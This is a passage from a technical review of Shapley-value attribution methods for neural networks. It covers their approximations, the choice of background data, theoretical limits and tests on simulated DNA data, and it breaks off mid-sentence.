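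As *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) explains, these attributions are Aumann–Shapley values, which come from the economics of sharing costs, rather than ordinary Shapley values. Ordinary Shapley values are calculated by switching features on completely, one after another, while Aumann–Shapley values are calculated by bringing in all features gradually and at the same time. In the protein example, B remains the scarcer protein along the whole line from zero to 3 units of A and 1 unit of B, so the output responds only to B. B therefore gets an attribution of 1 and A gets 0. Measuring the gradient at more points would not change these attributions.

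A single baseline also creates blind spots. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel in the actual image has not moved, so its attribution is zero whatever the network does with it. This could be a serious problem for chest X-rays, where air-filled lungs look dark. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed averaging over many baselines $x'$ from the background data $D$:

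$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Erion and colleagues named this method expected gradients. For each draw, the program picks a random background example and a random point on the line, so the computed values contain some sampling noise. They compared the method with integrated gradients on simulated data, using 18 measures of whether an explanation ranks influential features highly. Expected gradients did better on almost all of them, but usually by only a few per cent. These measures do not show how close either method comes to exact Shapley values.

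The table compares the methods. Its last column gives the attributions of proteins A and B when the background is a single example with neither protein.

| Method | What it approximates | Main weakness | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | Shapley value | Slow, random error | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| KernelSHAP | Shapley value | Slow, random error | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepSHAP with Rescale | Shapley value | Can miss joint effects | 0 and 1 |
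| DeepSHAP with RevealCancel | Shapley value | Slower, still inexact in general | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | Aumann–Shapley value | Depends on one baseline | 0 and 1 |
| Expected gradients | Aumann–Shapley value, averaged over the background | Random error | 0 and 1 |

### Two genes that rise and fall together

Even exact Shapley values can differ depending on how the value function fills in unknown features. For example, suppose a model takes the activity of two genes as input but uses only gene 1, so that $f = x_1$. The activity of each gene follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The genes are co-expressed, meaning that their activity tends to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. In one patient, both genes have a value of 1.

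The marginal value function fills in an unknown gene from the background data, ignoring the known gene. The conditional value function uses values that are likely given the known gene. If only gene 2 is known and its value is 1, gene 1 is probably high as well, with an expected value of 0.8.

| Genes known | Marginal value function | Conditional value function |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Gene 1 | 1 | 1 |
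| Gene 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the marginal value function, gene 1 adds 1 in either order and gene 2 adds nothing, so their attributions are 1 and 0. With the conditional value function, gene 1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.6. Gene 2 adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.4.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both answers can be useful. Marginal attributions, also called interventional, are true to the model, which ignores gene 2, while conditional attributions, also called observational, are true to the data, in which gene 2 carries information about gene 1.

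The marginal version is best justified when a user wants to know what would change a model's output. Chen and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts loan defaults. They changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model hardly used. In another test, they trained a mortality model without body mass index. Body mass index still received sizeable conditional attributions, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features the model used.

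Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional version for biological discovery. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, chose 40 of the genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, to predict the response. No matter how many top-ranked genes they counted, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did.

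This advantage is partly due to the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, a linear model that tends to keep correlated genes together, the marginal ranking also recovered more of the right genes. More importantly, an explanation that is true to the data may still be wrong about the biology. In the two-gene example, gene 2 gets 0.4 whether it contributes to the disease or merely rises and falls with a gene that does. Spreading credit can raise the rank of a causal gene that the model did not use, but it can equally raise the rank of a gene with no role in the disease.

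Kumar and colleagues (2020) object to both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The marginal version combines values that do not belong together. For example, if a model receives height, weight and body mass index, the program may replace the weight but leave the body mass index unchanged, creating a patient who could not exist. The network was not trained on such patients, so its outputs for them may be meaningless, yet those outputs affect the attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair.

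The conditional version avoids impossible patients, but it requires estimating how the features depend on each other for every coalition. This takes another model, which may be wrong. Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant feature changes the attributions. If the data include a third gene that always has the same value as gene 2, gene 1's conditional attribution drops from 0.6 to about 0.47, and the two identical genes get about 0.27 each. Together they get more credit than gene 1, although the model still uses only gene 1. The marginal attributions for the three genes are 1, 0 and 0.

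*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of version as controversial, but explanations of deep networks mostly use the marginal version because the usual software, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP, does. The resulting attributions are therefore meant to be true to the model.

Researchers use the term "SHAP values" for different quantities, which makes the differences easy to miss. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function but then assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable, which in effect gives the marginal one. A paper may therefore print the conditional formula but report marginal values. Another may use GradientExplainer, the SHAP routine for expected gradients, and report averaged Aumann–Shapley values under the same name. To compare their results, a reader needs to know which routine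 and background data the researchers used, and whether they explained a probability or some other output.

### Comparisons with exact values

Ancona and colleagues compared several methods with the exact values for the Parkinson's network and the near-exact values for the DNA and digit networks. They used a single baseline of zero, which makes DeepSHAP the same as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. They also tested their own method, which replaces the many coalitions of a given size with a probability distribution and passes its mean and variance through the network. With this method, the number of network runs grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature.

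Ancona and colleagues' method came closer to the exact values than DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on all three networks. Shapley sampling overtook it only after many more runs. For the DNA network, the best of the fast backward methods was a mixture of the two DeepLIFT rules, with Rescale in the early layers and RevealCancel in the last one. Ancona and colleagues describe backward methods in general as fast but coarse. They had an interest in their own method doing well, but the exact values are an objective standard, and the results agree with the theory's predictions.

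Lamens and Bajorath (2025), in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models*, trained four types of model for each of ten proteins to predict whether a molecule acts on that protein. They described each molecule by 2,048 yes-or-no features that record its chemical substructures. For each type of model, they compared KernelSHAP with a method designed for that type. The two methods agreed closely for random forests, with a correlation of 0.97, but disagreed for the other three types.

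Two of these three types were support vector machines, which classify a molecule by its similarity to training examples. Their Shapley values can be calculated exactly. KernelSHAP's values differed markedly from the exact ones, perhaps partly because Lamens and Bajorath calculated the exact values on a different, logarithmic scale. The third type was a neural network with a single hidden layer, for which they compared KernelSHAP with DeepSHAP. The two methods disagreed. Both are approximations, so at least one was inaccurate, but the comparison doesn't show which.

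KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP disagreed more about how much credit each feature deserved than about which features were useful. With KernelSHAP, fewer than 20% of the features accounted for 90% of the total attribution, while with DeepSHAP, more than 30% were needed for active molecules. Yet when Lamens and Bajorath retrained the models on only the highest-ranked features, both rankings led to similar accuracy. Either method might therefore be adequate for choosing a short list of predictive features, but the two could give different estimates of how much a particular substructure contributed.

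Boetius and colleagues have since developed VeriSHAP, a program that can compute exact values for somewhat larger problems. It sorts the coalitions into groups, such as all those that include age but not lactate. For each group, it calculates a guaranteed minimum and maximum for a feature's contribution, without running the network on every coalition. It then splits groups into smaller ones until the overall range is narrow enough. A group needs no further splitting if the contribution does not vary within it.

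On networks for tabular data, listing every coalition worked for up to 20 features before the computer ran out of memory. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features, taking a median of about five minutes per explanation at 25. With 30 features, it narrowed each value to within 1% of the network's output. With 60, it narrowed each value to within 10%, although it failed on three data sets with fewer features. For a network that reads digits, the researchers divided each image into 64 squares, and VeriSHAP found exact values in only 34 seconds because many combinations of squares gave the same output.

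The time needed to compute an exact explanation depends on the type of network as well as the number of features. For one data set, it took 25 seconds for a plain network with ReLUs, 199 seconds for a larger one with connections that skip layers, and 670 seconds for one with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. None of these problems is close in size to a brain scan or a table of thousands of genes. For inputs that large, nobody can currently measure how far DeepSHAP or KernelSHAP is from the exact values, and an approximation that is accurate with 25 features may be less accurate with 25,000.

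VeriSHAP also shows that a single estimate can be misleading. One run of KernelSHAP was faster than the exact calculation but came with no estimate of its error. To estimate that error, Boetius and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 100 times. For the data set just mentioned, this took 346 seconds, much longer than the exact calculation for the plain network, and was still less accurate.

### Background data

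Shapley values are exact only for a particular set of background data. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes them as explaining a prediction "in contrast to a distribution of background points". Changing the background changes the explanation, even if the network and the patient stay the same.

In 2019, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction that a 67-year-old man was likely to die within 15 years. Compared with the general population, his age and sex were the main reasons for his high predicted risk. Compared with other men over 60, neither mattered much and other features became more important, although the network's output was the same. The first comparison would suit a study of what drives mortality predictions across the population. A doctor deciding whether the man is unusually ill for his age would want the second.

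With a single baseline, a feature's attribution can depend on an arbitrary choice of how the feature is coded. Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and sex, with a baseline of zero for every feature. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and women as 1, but −10 if the codes are reversed, even though the two models make identical predictions. For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues obtained sensible results by comparing each sequence with shuffled versions of itself, which have the same letters but lack most of the motifs.

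The number of background examples also affects the explanations. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, trained a network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 measurements, using records of 44,918 hospital admissions. They explained its predictions with DeepExplainer, the SHAP routine for DeepSHAP, and varied only the background. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 patients, they drew 100 random sets from the training data and compared the resulting explanations.

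The SHAP documentation suggests that 100 examples are enough, but the attributions varied considerably at that size. For age, the variance was about 14 times as high as with 1,000 patients. Yuan and colleagues also divided each ranking of the measurements into quarters and compared the quarters across rankings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.87 with 100 patients and 0.92 with 1,000. A stricter score, based on whether neighbouring measurements stayed in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle.

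The values therefore show fairly reliably whether a measurement is among the most important for this network, but not whether it ranks sixth or eighth. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background examples as computing resources allow, since the amount of computation rises in proportion to their number. They tested only one network on one data set, so the right number may be quite different for images or gene activity. A background of 100 examples is still common, and Boetius and colleagues used that number in 2026 for tabular data.

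A larger background sample makes the explanation more stable, but researchers must still choose which patients it should represent. Only 8.8% of the patients in the intensive-care data died, so a random background consists mostly of survivors. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends using equal numbers of patients who died and who survived. Balancing the background also changes the average risk that each patient is compared with. Suppose that the average predicted risk is 0.09 in the random background and 0.40 in the balanced one. For a patient with a predicted risk of 0.30, the attributions would add up to 0.21 with the random background and −0.10 with the balanced one. The same patient would look unusually ill in the first case and healthier than average in the second.

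## What mathematics says can be inferred from a Shapley value

The main mathematical argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Once the players and the value function are fixed, only one way of dividing the total has all four properties described earlier: completeness, symmetry, the null player property and linearity. The theorem is about dividing a total fairly, but doctors and biologists often want to know things like whether the predicted risk would fall if a patient's lactate fell. Other theorems show that an attribution may give no information about this.

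### Why only one rule has all four properties

The proof splits a game into simpler ones. The lactate and age example splits into three games, one for the 0.20 that lactate adds alone, one for the 0.10 that age adds alone and one for the 0.20 that the two add jointly. In the lactate game, age never changes the value, so the null player property gives age zero and completeness gives lactate the whole 0.20. In the age game, the same reasoning gives age the whole 0.10. In the joint game, neither feature adds anything without the other, so symmetry and completeness give them 0.10 each. By linearity, each feature's values from the three games can be added up, which gives 0.30 for lactate and 0.20 for age. Every value function can be split this way, so the four properties determine the result uniquely.

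Without linearity, the other three properties would not be enough to determine the Shapley value. A rule that divides the total equally among all features that ever make a difference would also have those three properties, and it would give lactate and age 0.25 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that such a rule would be useless for a linear model, because the result would not depend on the size of the coefficients. But they see little reason to require linearity for models that don't simply add up their inputs, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls linearity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms.

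The theorem offers no help in choosing between the marginal and the conditional value function, or between single pixels and whole brain regions.

Lundberg and Lee based their version on a theorem that the game theorist Peyton Young proved in 1985. It uses a property that they call consistency: if a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its attribution must be at least as large. Consistency does not imply symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee believed it did. Van Batenburg's counterexample is a rule that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. Suppose the output is 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features, and 3 with both. Removing one feature lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing the other lowers it from 1 to 0, so the attributions are 2 and 1, whereas the Shapley values are 1.5 each.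 The rule has every property on Lundberg and Lee's list, yet it treats two interchangeable features differently.

Van Batenburg also found that Lundberg and Lee's printed formula can give the wrong total when some features are missing from the input. The corrected theorem includes symmetry and applies it and consistency only to the features that are present. These corrections repair the proof without changing the ordinary Shapley value.

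*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) extended the uniqueness theorem to networks with several outputs. If a network predicts age, sex and metabolic risk from the same blood sample, the four properties require a separate set of attributions for each output. Researchers already computed attributions this way, but without a proof that the properties required it.

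### Credit for a prediction and the effect of a change

Kumar and colleagues argue that these properties don't match what people want from an explanation. One of their examples is a model with a single input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, and a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the attribution to $x$ is 2. An output of 2 is the highest this model can give, so any change in $x$ would lower it. But someone who wanted a higher output might conclude from the attribution that increasing $x$ would help.

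In another of their examples, a model multiplies its inputs, which are independent and have an average of zero. If any input is unknown, the average output is zero, so all inputs get equal Shapley values. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 0.5. But adding 0.1 to the smaller input would double the output, while adding 0.1 to the larger one would raise it by only 1%.

These attributions are defensible as shares of credit. In the product model, neither input has any effect on average without the other, so splitting the credit equally is reasonable. But a share of credit is not a forecast of what would happen if the input changed.

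Kumar and colleagues also doubt that people want credit to be split at all. In their example, taken from the philosophy of explanation, a beetle grows long wings only if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its wings by the temperature, because the temperature was necessary, whereas either mutation could have replaced the other. The Shapley value also favours the temperature. If this beetle is compared with one that has neither mutation and lives at another temperature, the temperature gets two thirds of the credit and each mutation gets one sixth. But a reader can't tell from these numbers alone that the temperature was necessary and that either mutation was replaceable.

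### Guessing how a model responds near an input

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, final version 2024). They consider a user who wants to know how the model's output changes when one feature moves slightly from its present value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the predicted risk rises with lactate and that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and may use any rule to choose between the hypotheses.

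Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is the lowest value among all models that fit the relevant hypothesis. For any guess that ignores the attributions, the two add up to 1. A coin toss, for example, scores 0.5 on each.

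The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The background data include values of the feature outside the small range that the user is asking about. This is nearly always true.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Networks with ReLUs can do this if they are large enough.

Under these assumptions, every attribution method that is complete and linear satisfies

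$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Therefore, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing. Here, an attribution method is "linear" if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients meet this condition. The theorem doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which fail the condition when features are correlated because they can credit a gene that the model ignores.

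Three models, each with a single input, show how the problem arises. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. Each model's output is linear between the points in the table and keeps the same slope just beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

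With only one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Models A and B both get an attribution of 1, but a slightly higher input would raise A's output and lower B's. Model C is identical to A from 0.5 upwards, yet its attribution is 0 because its output is the same at the baseline and at the input. An attribution of 0 therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. The general proof similarly keeps a model's behaviour near the input fixed, whatever it is, and changes the model further away to produce any desired attribution.

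Trying another method from the same family is unlikely to help, because methods with these standard properties tend to produce similar attributions (*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, 2025). Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker support than it seems.

The theorem describes the worst case. Model B has to change direction between the baseline and the input, which networks trained on real data might rarely do. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For one simple family of curves with a single input, and for certain backgrounds, they calculated that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

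They also ran experiments with ten trained networks for each of eight data sets. Five data sets were tables, on subjects ranging from wine to the location of proteins in bacteria, and three contained small images. For 20 test examples per data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to infer the direction of the change and which features the output was especially sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images, where each feature was a single pixel.

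Bilodeau and colleagues' test of direction was harsher on SHAP than it needed to be, because it took a high attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. That inference fails even for a linear model, where the attribution is the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average. For a patient with below-average lactate, the attribution is negative even if higher lactate always means higher risk. A careful reader would allow for this, so the results partly reflect a crude, though probably common, way of reading the attributions. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every possible way of reading them.

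Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and testing the model directly. For example, to find out whether a network relies on a watermark in an X-ray, one can change the watermark many times and see whether the output changes. They prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. For a ten-pixel watermark in their example, about 20,000 runs of the network would detect a meaningful dependence more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features tested together, so this approach is best for narrow questions.

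### When attributions are informative

Knowing that a model is simple makes its attributions more useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, start with all the models a user considers possible. The prediction for one patient rules out some of them, and the attributions rule out more. They call an explanation informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions for other, randomly chosen patients. By this undemanding standard, exact marginal Shapley values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about shallow trees. For complex models, explaining the predictions for a limited number of additional patients does not solve the problem.

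In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the same group (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) suggests supplying the missing knowledge along with the attributions. They prove that Shapley values become informative if they come with a guarantee that they barely change for similar patients. This guarantee helps because of completeness. If a model has ten features and none of their attributions varies by more than 0.01 among these patients, the prediction cannot vary by more than 0.10.

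A stable attribution can still mislead. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses a model of heart disease and sees an attribution of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old patient. In a plot of many patients, the attribution for age rises to about zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient at 53. But in one of their examples, the predicted risk fell when the researchers changed only the patient's age, even though the plotted attributions rose with age. The attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also change with age, and a plot for age alone doesn't show this.

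The plot does show the model's response exactly if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up separate functions of each feature. Few deep networks are additive overall, but some may be nearly so for a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove that a network is nearly additive within a group if each attribution there depends almost entirely on its own feature. If other features account for a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ attributions, some additive model matches the network with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and ten features, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. With 1,000 genes, the limit is 10, which is too large to be useful for a predicted probability, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

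Their proposed card therefore includes a direct check. For a patient and the 50 most similar patients, the program varies the age and records the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If these changes are close in size, the doctor can read the plot as a guide to the model's response; otherwise, the card includes a warning not to read it that way. The check runs the model on altered inputs, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and the attributions serve mainly as a summary.

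### A test result that makes no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, object that exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature and none to a relevant one. One of their examples is a classifier with three yes-or-no features. In medical terms, it might use a blood test for adults and a urine test for children:

$$f = x_1 x_2 + (1-x_1)\,x_3$$

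Here $x_1$ is 1 for an adult and 0 for a child, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 1 if the blood test and the urine test are positive. All eight combinations are equally likely. The table shows the average output for two adults when only some of their features are known.

| Known features | Blood test negative, urine test positive | Both tests positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Age group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
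| Blood test | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Urine test | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Age group and blood test | 0 | 1 |
| Age group and urine test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both tests | 0.50 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

For the adult with the negative blood test, the output is 0. Age group and blood test guarantee this whatever the urine test shows, yet the urine test's attribution is 0.125. If the urine test comes first, it raises the average output from 0.50 to 0.75, because the patient might still be a child. It also adds 0.25 if it comes after the blood test but before the age group. These cases cover three of the six possible orders. In the other three, the urine test adds nothing, so the average is 0.125.

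For the adult with two positive tests, the age group gets an attribution of exactly zero. It contributes 0.25 in the order blood test, age group, urine test, −0.25 in the order urine test, age group, blood test, and zero in the other four orders. Huang and Marques-Silva nevertheless count the age group as relevant because the age group and the blood test together form one of the smallest sets of features that guarantee the output.

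Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that computed Shapley values for eligibility rules and concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on a trial's estimate of survival. But a rule could also have a value close to zero because it raises the estimate in combination with some rules and lowers it in combination with others, so that these effects cancel.

In a follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove that misleading classifiers of this kind exist for any number of features above two or three. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the approach to models that predict a number, by identifying which features keep the output close to its current value. Proving that such models exist does not show how often trained networks behave this way.

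The examples also do not contradict the null player property, because the urine test changes the average output when the age group is unknown. The value 0.125 is a reasonable measure of how much the urine test contributes, on average, when information about the patient arrives in random order. But it would mislead a doctor who wanted to know whether repeating the urine test could change this adult's result.

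One possible repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function, so that a coalition has value 1 if its features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. For the adult with the negative blood test, age group and blood test then get 0.5 each and the urine test gets zero. For the other adult, the blood test gets two thirds and the other two features get one sixth each. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) presents measures derived from the Shapley value as good candidates for overcoming such drawbacks, but finds that even for very simple classifiers, no known method can always decide quickly whether a feature is relevant. Requiring features to guarantee the output may also be too strict for a network with thousands of continuous inputs, since an extreme value of almost any of them might change the output.

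### Similar models and similar explanations

Although different models can have the same attributions, similar models must have similar ones, at least under certain conditions. Biccari and colleagues prove that for two models $f$ and $g$, with the same patient and the same background,

$$\max_i\,|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \;\le\; 2\,\sup_x |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

The right-hand side is twice the largest difference between the two models' outputs for any patient who could occur in the population. If the predicted risks never differ by more than 0.01, for example, no attribution differs by more than 0.02. This is because the average output of any coalition differs by at most 0.01 between the models. A feature's contribution to a coalition is the difference between two such averages, so it differs by at most 0.02. The attribution is an average of these contributions, so it also differs by at most 0.02.

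This guarantee is useful for an attribution of 0.30 but not for one of 0.01. It also depends on the largest difference between the models, and two networks with the same accuracy may disagree strongly about a few patients. It limits changes in the attributions but not in their ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features with equal effects. For every model that ranks one above the other, there is an equally accurate model that reverses the order. In experiments with the SHAP software, the order of such features flipped about half the time.

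Most importantly, Biccari and colleagues use exact values and the conditional value function, whereas most software approximates marginal values. The two networks from the earlier example, one relying on gene A and the other on gene B, agree on every real patient, so the theorem requires their conditional attributions to be identical. Each gene does get 0.15 in both networks when both genes are on. The marginal attributions differ because the marginal method also runs the networks on artificial patients with only one gene on, and the networks' outputs differ for those patients. According to *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026), conditional values estimated from data are guaranteed to change smoothly with a network's weights only if the network, the background distribution and the estimation procedure are all sufficiently well behaved.

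The conditional attributions are stable in this example, but they give half the credit to gene B, which has no effect on the disease. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to include causal knowledge by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a researcher knows that gene A switches on gene B, only the order with A first counts, so gene A gets 0.3 and gene B gets zero for both networks. To get this correct answer, the researcher must already know how the genes are related, which is often what the study was meant to find out.

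## Tests on simulated data where the right answer is known

Theorems can prove that attributions may mislead, but they don't show how well attributions work for networks trained on realistic data. Simulations provide some evidence on this. Researchers insert a chosen signal, such as a motif, into some random DNA sequences and label each sequence by whether it contains the signal. They then train a network to predict the labels and check whether the largest attributions fall on the signal.

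The weakness of this design is that the researchers know what determines the labels but not how the network predicts them. If a network recognises a motif by its first four letters, a faithful explanation that highlights only those letters will score worse than an unfaithful one that highlights the whole motif.

Even an accurate network may rely on more than the motif it was trained to recognise. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise the motif of a protein called SPI1, and it classified 88% of sequences correctly. Accuracy fell to 55% on sequences they constructed without the motif but with other short fragments to which the network's first layer responded strongly. It fell to 48% when they kept the motif and added fragments that suppressed the first layer's response. They designed these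 sequences to cause errors in this particular network, so ordinary DNA would probably cause far fewer. But because the network evidently relied on more than the motif, a faithful explanation would also highlight some of the other fragments, and a simulation test would count those highlights as errors.

### Planted motifs

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on the motifs of GATA1 and TAL1, two proteins that regulate genes. They inserted up to three copies of each motif into random sequences of 200 letters. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither. They trained one network to predict whether each sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both.

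A good explanation of the GATA1 prediction should credit GATA1 motifs and ignore TAL1 motifs, while a good explanation of the joint prediction should credit both. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally failed on the joint prediction, giving a clear TAL1 motif a total attribution of zero or less in some sequences that contained both motifs. The earlier example of two proteins that form a complex shows the same weakness. Using the RevealCancel rule in the network's last layer solved the problem, but using it in every layer made the attributions noisier. The usual DeepSHAP software applies the Rescale rule, so it shares this weakness.

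RevealCancel split the credit among TAL1 motifs in the same sequence, so a small attribution doesn't necessarily mean that a protein binds weakly at that site.

Tseng and colleagues had less encouraging results with the same two motifs. They used sequences of 500 letters and removed accidental copies of the motifs from the random background. Without this step, more than 12% of random backgrounds would contain a perfect match to a motif as short as GATA1's. They explained a standard network with integrated gradients, DeepSHAP, and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records how the output responds. In the five sequences they show, all three methods gave maps so noisy that the motif was hard to locate. The methods sometimes disagreed about whether the motif had raised or lowered the prediction.

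Tseng and colleagues describe this network's accuracy as near-perfect, but they report 83.8% for the standard network on this task in their results table. A network that misclassifies one sequence in six may not have learned the motifs well, in which case some of the noise would accurately reflect what the network learned. The mutagenesis maps were also noisy, which supports this interpretation because mutagenesis measures the effect of each change directly, without DeepSHAP's approximations.

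Combining thousands of maps works better than reading them one at a time. A program called MoDISco cuts out the stretches with high attributions, groups similar ones and averages each group into a motif. Tseng and colleagues applied it to DeepSHAP attributions from standard networks on six simulated tasks:

| Planted motifs | Network's accuracy | Times MoDISco found each motif | Patterns that matched no planted motif |
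|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1 | 88.7% | 17 | 10 |
| TAL1, GATA1 | 83.8% | 10, 3 | 7 |
| E2F6, MAX | 89.5% | 10, 5 | 4 |
| JUND (two forms) | 98.1% | 22, 5 | 2 |
| REST (left half, right half) | 77.1% | 9, 4 | 7 |
| SPI1, CTCF | 86.0% | 11, 2 | 13 |

MoDISco found every motif in the table, which is good evidence that DeepSHAP attributions contain information about the planted signal. But it also produced 43 patterns that matched no planted motif. With real DNA, a biologist might mistake some of these for newly discovered motifs. The most accurate network had the fewest such patterns, although six tasks are too few to establish a trend.

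Locating individual copies of the motifs was harder. When Tseng and colleagues scanned the TAL1 and GATA1 sequences with the motifs from MoDISco, 86% of the sites they identified were real, but they found only 53% of the planted ones. Some of these errors may come from the scanning program rather than the attributions. Tseng and colleagues' main aim was to promote their own network, whose first layer learns one motif per filter, and the comparison favored it. Their network found all the motifs in the table and no extra patterns.

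REST's motif is a demanding test because the distance between its two halves can vary. Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2025), in *BaGGLS*, planted it in simulated DNA and trained five networks. They searched the sequences for 755 known human motifs and averaged the integrated gradients over each match. They then used a regression to select the most important effects from 1,500 candidates, which included single motifs and pairs. The pair formed by the two halves was among the top 20 effects in 82.7% of the 225 combinations of network and test data, and the individual halves were in 68.4% and 76.6%. The analysis quite often missed part of the planted signal, even with a list of known motifs and a statistical method designed for noisy attributions.

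### Noise from inputs that are not DNA

Some of the noise in these maps comes from the way DNA is encoded. The network receives four numbers for each position, one per letter. An A is (1, 0, 0, 0), a C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Since the four numbers always add up to 1, the network is never trained on an input such as (1, 1, 1, 1), and its output for such an input could be almost anything. But a gradient is calculated as if the four numbers could change independently, so it includes the effect of raising all four together, which no change to a DNA sequence can do.

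Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, proposed removing this meaningless part by subtracting the average of the four gradients at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b \in \{A,C,G,T\}} G_{l,b}$$

Here $G_{l,a}$ is the gradient for letter $a$ at position $l$. Suppose a sequence has an A at a position where the gradient is 0.5 for every letter. Replacing the A with a C removes 0.5 and adds 0.5, so the letter makes no difference, but an uncorrected map shows 0.5 for the A. The correction reduces it to zero. If the gradient were 0.9 for A and 0.5 for the other letters, the corrected values would be 0.3 for A and −0.1 for each of the others.

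Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 simulated sequences. In half of the classification task, the sequences contained three to five motifs from a small set of five proteins, and in the other half the motifs came from a much larger set. They trained each of four types of network 50 times and measured recovery in three ways:

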